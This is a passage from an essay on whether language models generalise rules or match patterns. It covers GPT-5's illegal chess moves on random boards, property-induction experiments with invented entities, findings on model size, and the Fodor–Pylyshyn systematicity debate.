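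Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. But the player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check has far fewer legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check but only 0.9% of those without one. The other models did worse on random boards even without a check, so unfamiliarity does seem to matter for them, but less than it appears from the table.

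There is no human baseline for these positions. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which novices and experts identified checks with an error rate under 1% even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols, though the unfamiliar notation slowed them down. That task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded board. The participants could also see the board, while the models had to reconstruct it from a line of text, which may also break into unusual tokens when the position is strange.

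The researchers also argue that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because each 1,000 tokens of it reduced GPT-5's losses by 22.5% in known openings but only 3.8% on random boards. Measuring the benefit per 1,000 tokens favours this conclusion, because GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on the random boards, and the later part of a long calculation may well add less than the first. Measured in pawns, reasoning helped most on the random boards.

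### How far a new fact spreads

Someone who hears that robins have sesamoid bones will expect sparrows to have them too, but will be less sure about whales. Psychologists call this property induction. As in the number game, the examples don't settle the answer, so experimenters look at which conclusions a learner favours. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) found that GPT-4's judgements matched people's fairly well, while GPT-3's did not. But both models had been trained on a great deal of text about real animals.

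*Latent Taxonomies*, an October study by Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), used invented entities with invented properties. The eight entities, with names such as *bisder* and *ruper*, formed two groups of four, each divided into two pairs. Entities in the same pair shared the most properties. The researchers took partly trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and kept training them on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these properties. The sentences never mentioned the groups.

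One further property appeared with only one member of a pair, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". If the model had learned the pairs, it should extend this property to *ruper* more readily than a property of some more distant entity. The researchers measured this as

advantage = log P(partner's property | ruper) − average of log P(distant entity's property | ruper)

The models showed a positive advantage, meaning that they favoured the partner's property, although they were trained only to predict the next piece of text. The advantage disappeared when the shared properties were removed, so that nothing indicated the pairs. The whole tree of groups could also be reconstructed from the internal representations of the eight names in one of the billion-parameter models.

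Given the same training text, larger models memorised the new facts faster but, less expectedly, had a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly store every fact separately, so it has less need to learn the groups. It may be easier for a small model to represent what the members of a group have in common. Larger networks similarly had a higher threshold in the regression experiment, but this doesn't mean that size is always a disadvantage. Among models of the same size, those with more ordinary training beforehand usually generalised better.

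Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the opposite in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. In one, 100 unrelated tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. Half of the 10,000 pairs appeared in training and the rest in the test, so memorising pairs wasn't enough. When examples of the task were rare, only the larger models learned it well enough to handle new pairs.

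Huang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting between examples. In a small model, training on common material overwrites what the model has just learned from a rare example, so it has to start again at the next one. A larger model retains more and can build on it, which helps it learn a general rule. In line with this, spacing the same number of examples further apart made learning worse.

The two results may be compatible. Sobotka and colleagues included their facts in every batch of training text for 5,000 steps, so even a small model had little time to forget them, and the properties of eight entities are few enough to memorise one by one. Huang and colleagues' rare task had thousands of pairs and long gaps between examples. Larger models may have an advantage when examples of a rule are rare and far apart, but a disadvantage when a few facts recur so often that they are easy to memorise.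 Nobody has tested this directly, and all of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

Property induction is a form of rule induction, but most of this learning happened through weight changes over thousands of repetitions. That is very different from working out a rule from four examples in a prompt. In one experiment closer to this, Sobotka and colleagues taught two models the groups in training and introduced the further properties only in the prompt. The models extended a property to the partner of the entity that had it. When the prompt implied different groups, they followed the prompt after enough repetitions.

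### Pattern matching or experience?

Critics take neural networks' dependence on coverage as a sign that the networks match patterns without grasping rules. The argument goes back to a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and explained this by proposing that the mind represents John, Mary and seeing as separate parts that it can rearrange. They argued that a network could learn to handle both sentences, but that nothing in its design ensures that a network that handles one will handle the other.

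These critics want to know why a network's abilities go together, so by their standard no test score could show that it has met the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences. A speaker could know all four from a list and never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows exactly those four. Researchers can look for an explanation inside a network. Li and Webb's small networks represented a word's role separately only after varied training, so the design doesn't guarantee such a mechanism.

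Defenders of networks reply that people depend on experience too. Lake and Baroni point out that young children can't combine functions as adults do, and that mathematics, logic and programming take years of schooling. The adults in their experiment had never seen *fep* or *kiki*, but they had been learning words and following instructions all their lives. This experience can also mislead people, as it did when the adults tended to expect one circle per word.

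*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that training on many tasks is formally connected to Bayesian inference, with the training supplying the prior. Every learner needs a prior from somewhere, so dependence on training isn't by itself a sign of shallowness.

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that people had no practice on thousands of similar grammars, whereas the network trained on the kind of task it faced in the test. A defender of the network could answer that people have been counting since childhood, so "nine times" lies well within their experience. That is a fair answer for nine, but it works less well for the missing four, because the network had practised with the numbers on either side of four and still failed on it.

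The regression network needed to train on thousands of rules, but it could then learn new ones that were not close to any of them. The network trained on invented grammars had seen 100,000 of them and still failed on rules very close to those it had trained on. "Pattern matching" describes the grammar network reasonably well but the regression network poorly. The amount of training can't explain the difference, which probably comes from what varied during training. The coefficients in the regression rules could take any value, while the number of circles always came from a short list.

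It is hard to say which case a commercial model resembles on a given puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8, which reached gold level at the 2026 olympiad, has surely read about thousands of grammatical rules, perhaps enough to pass some threshold for rules of that kind. Raventós and colleagues could count their rules because they had made them, but they note that it isn't clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are.
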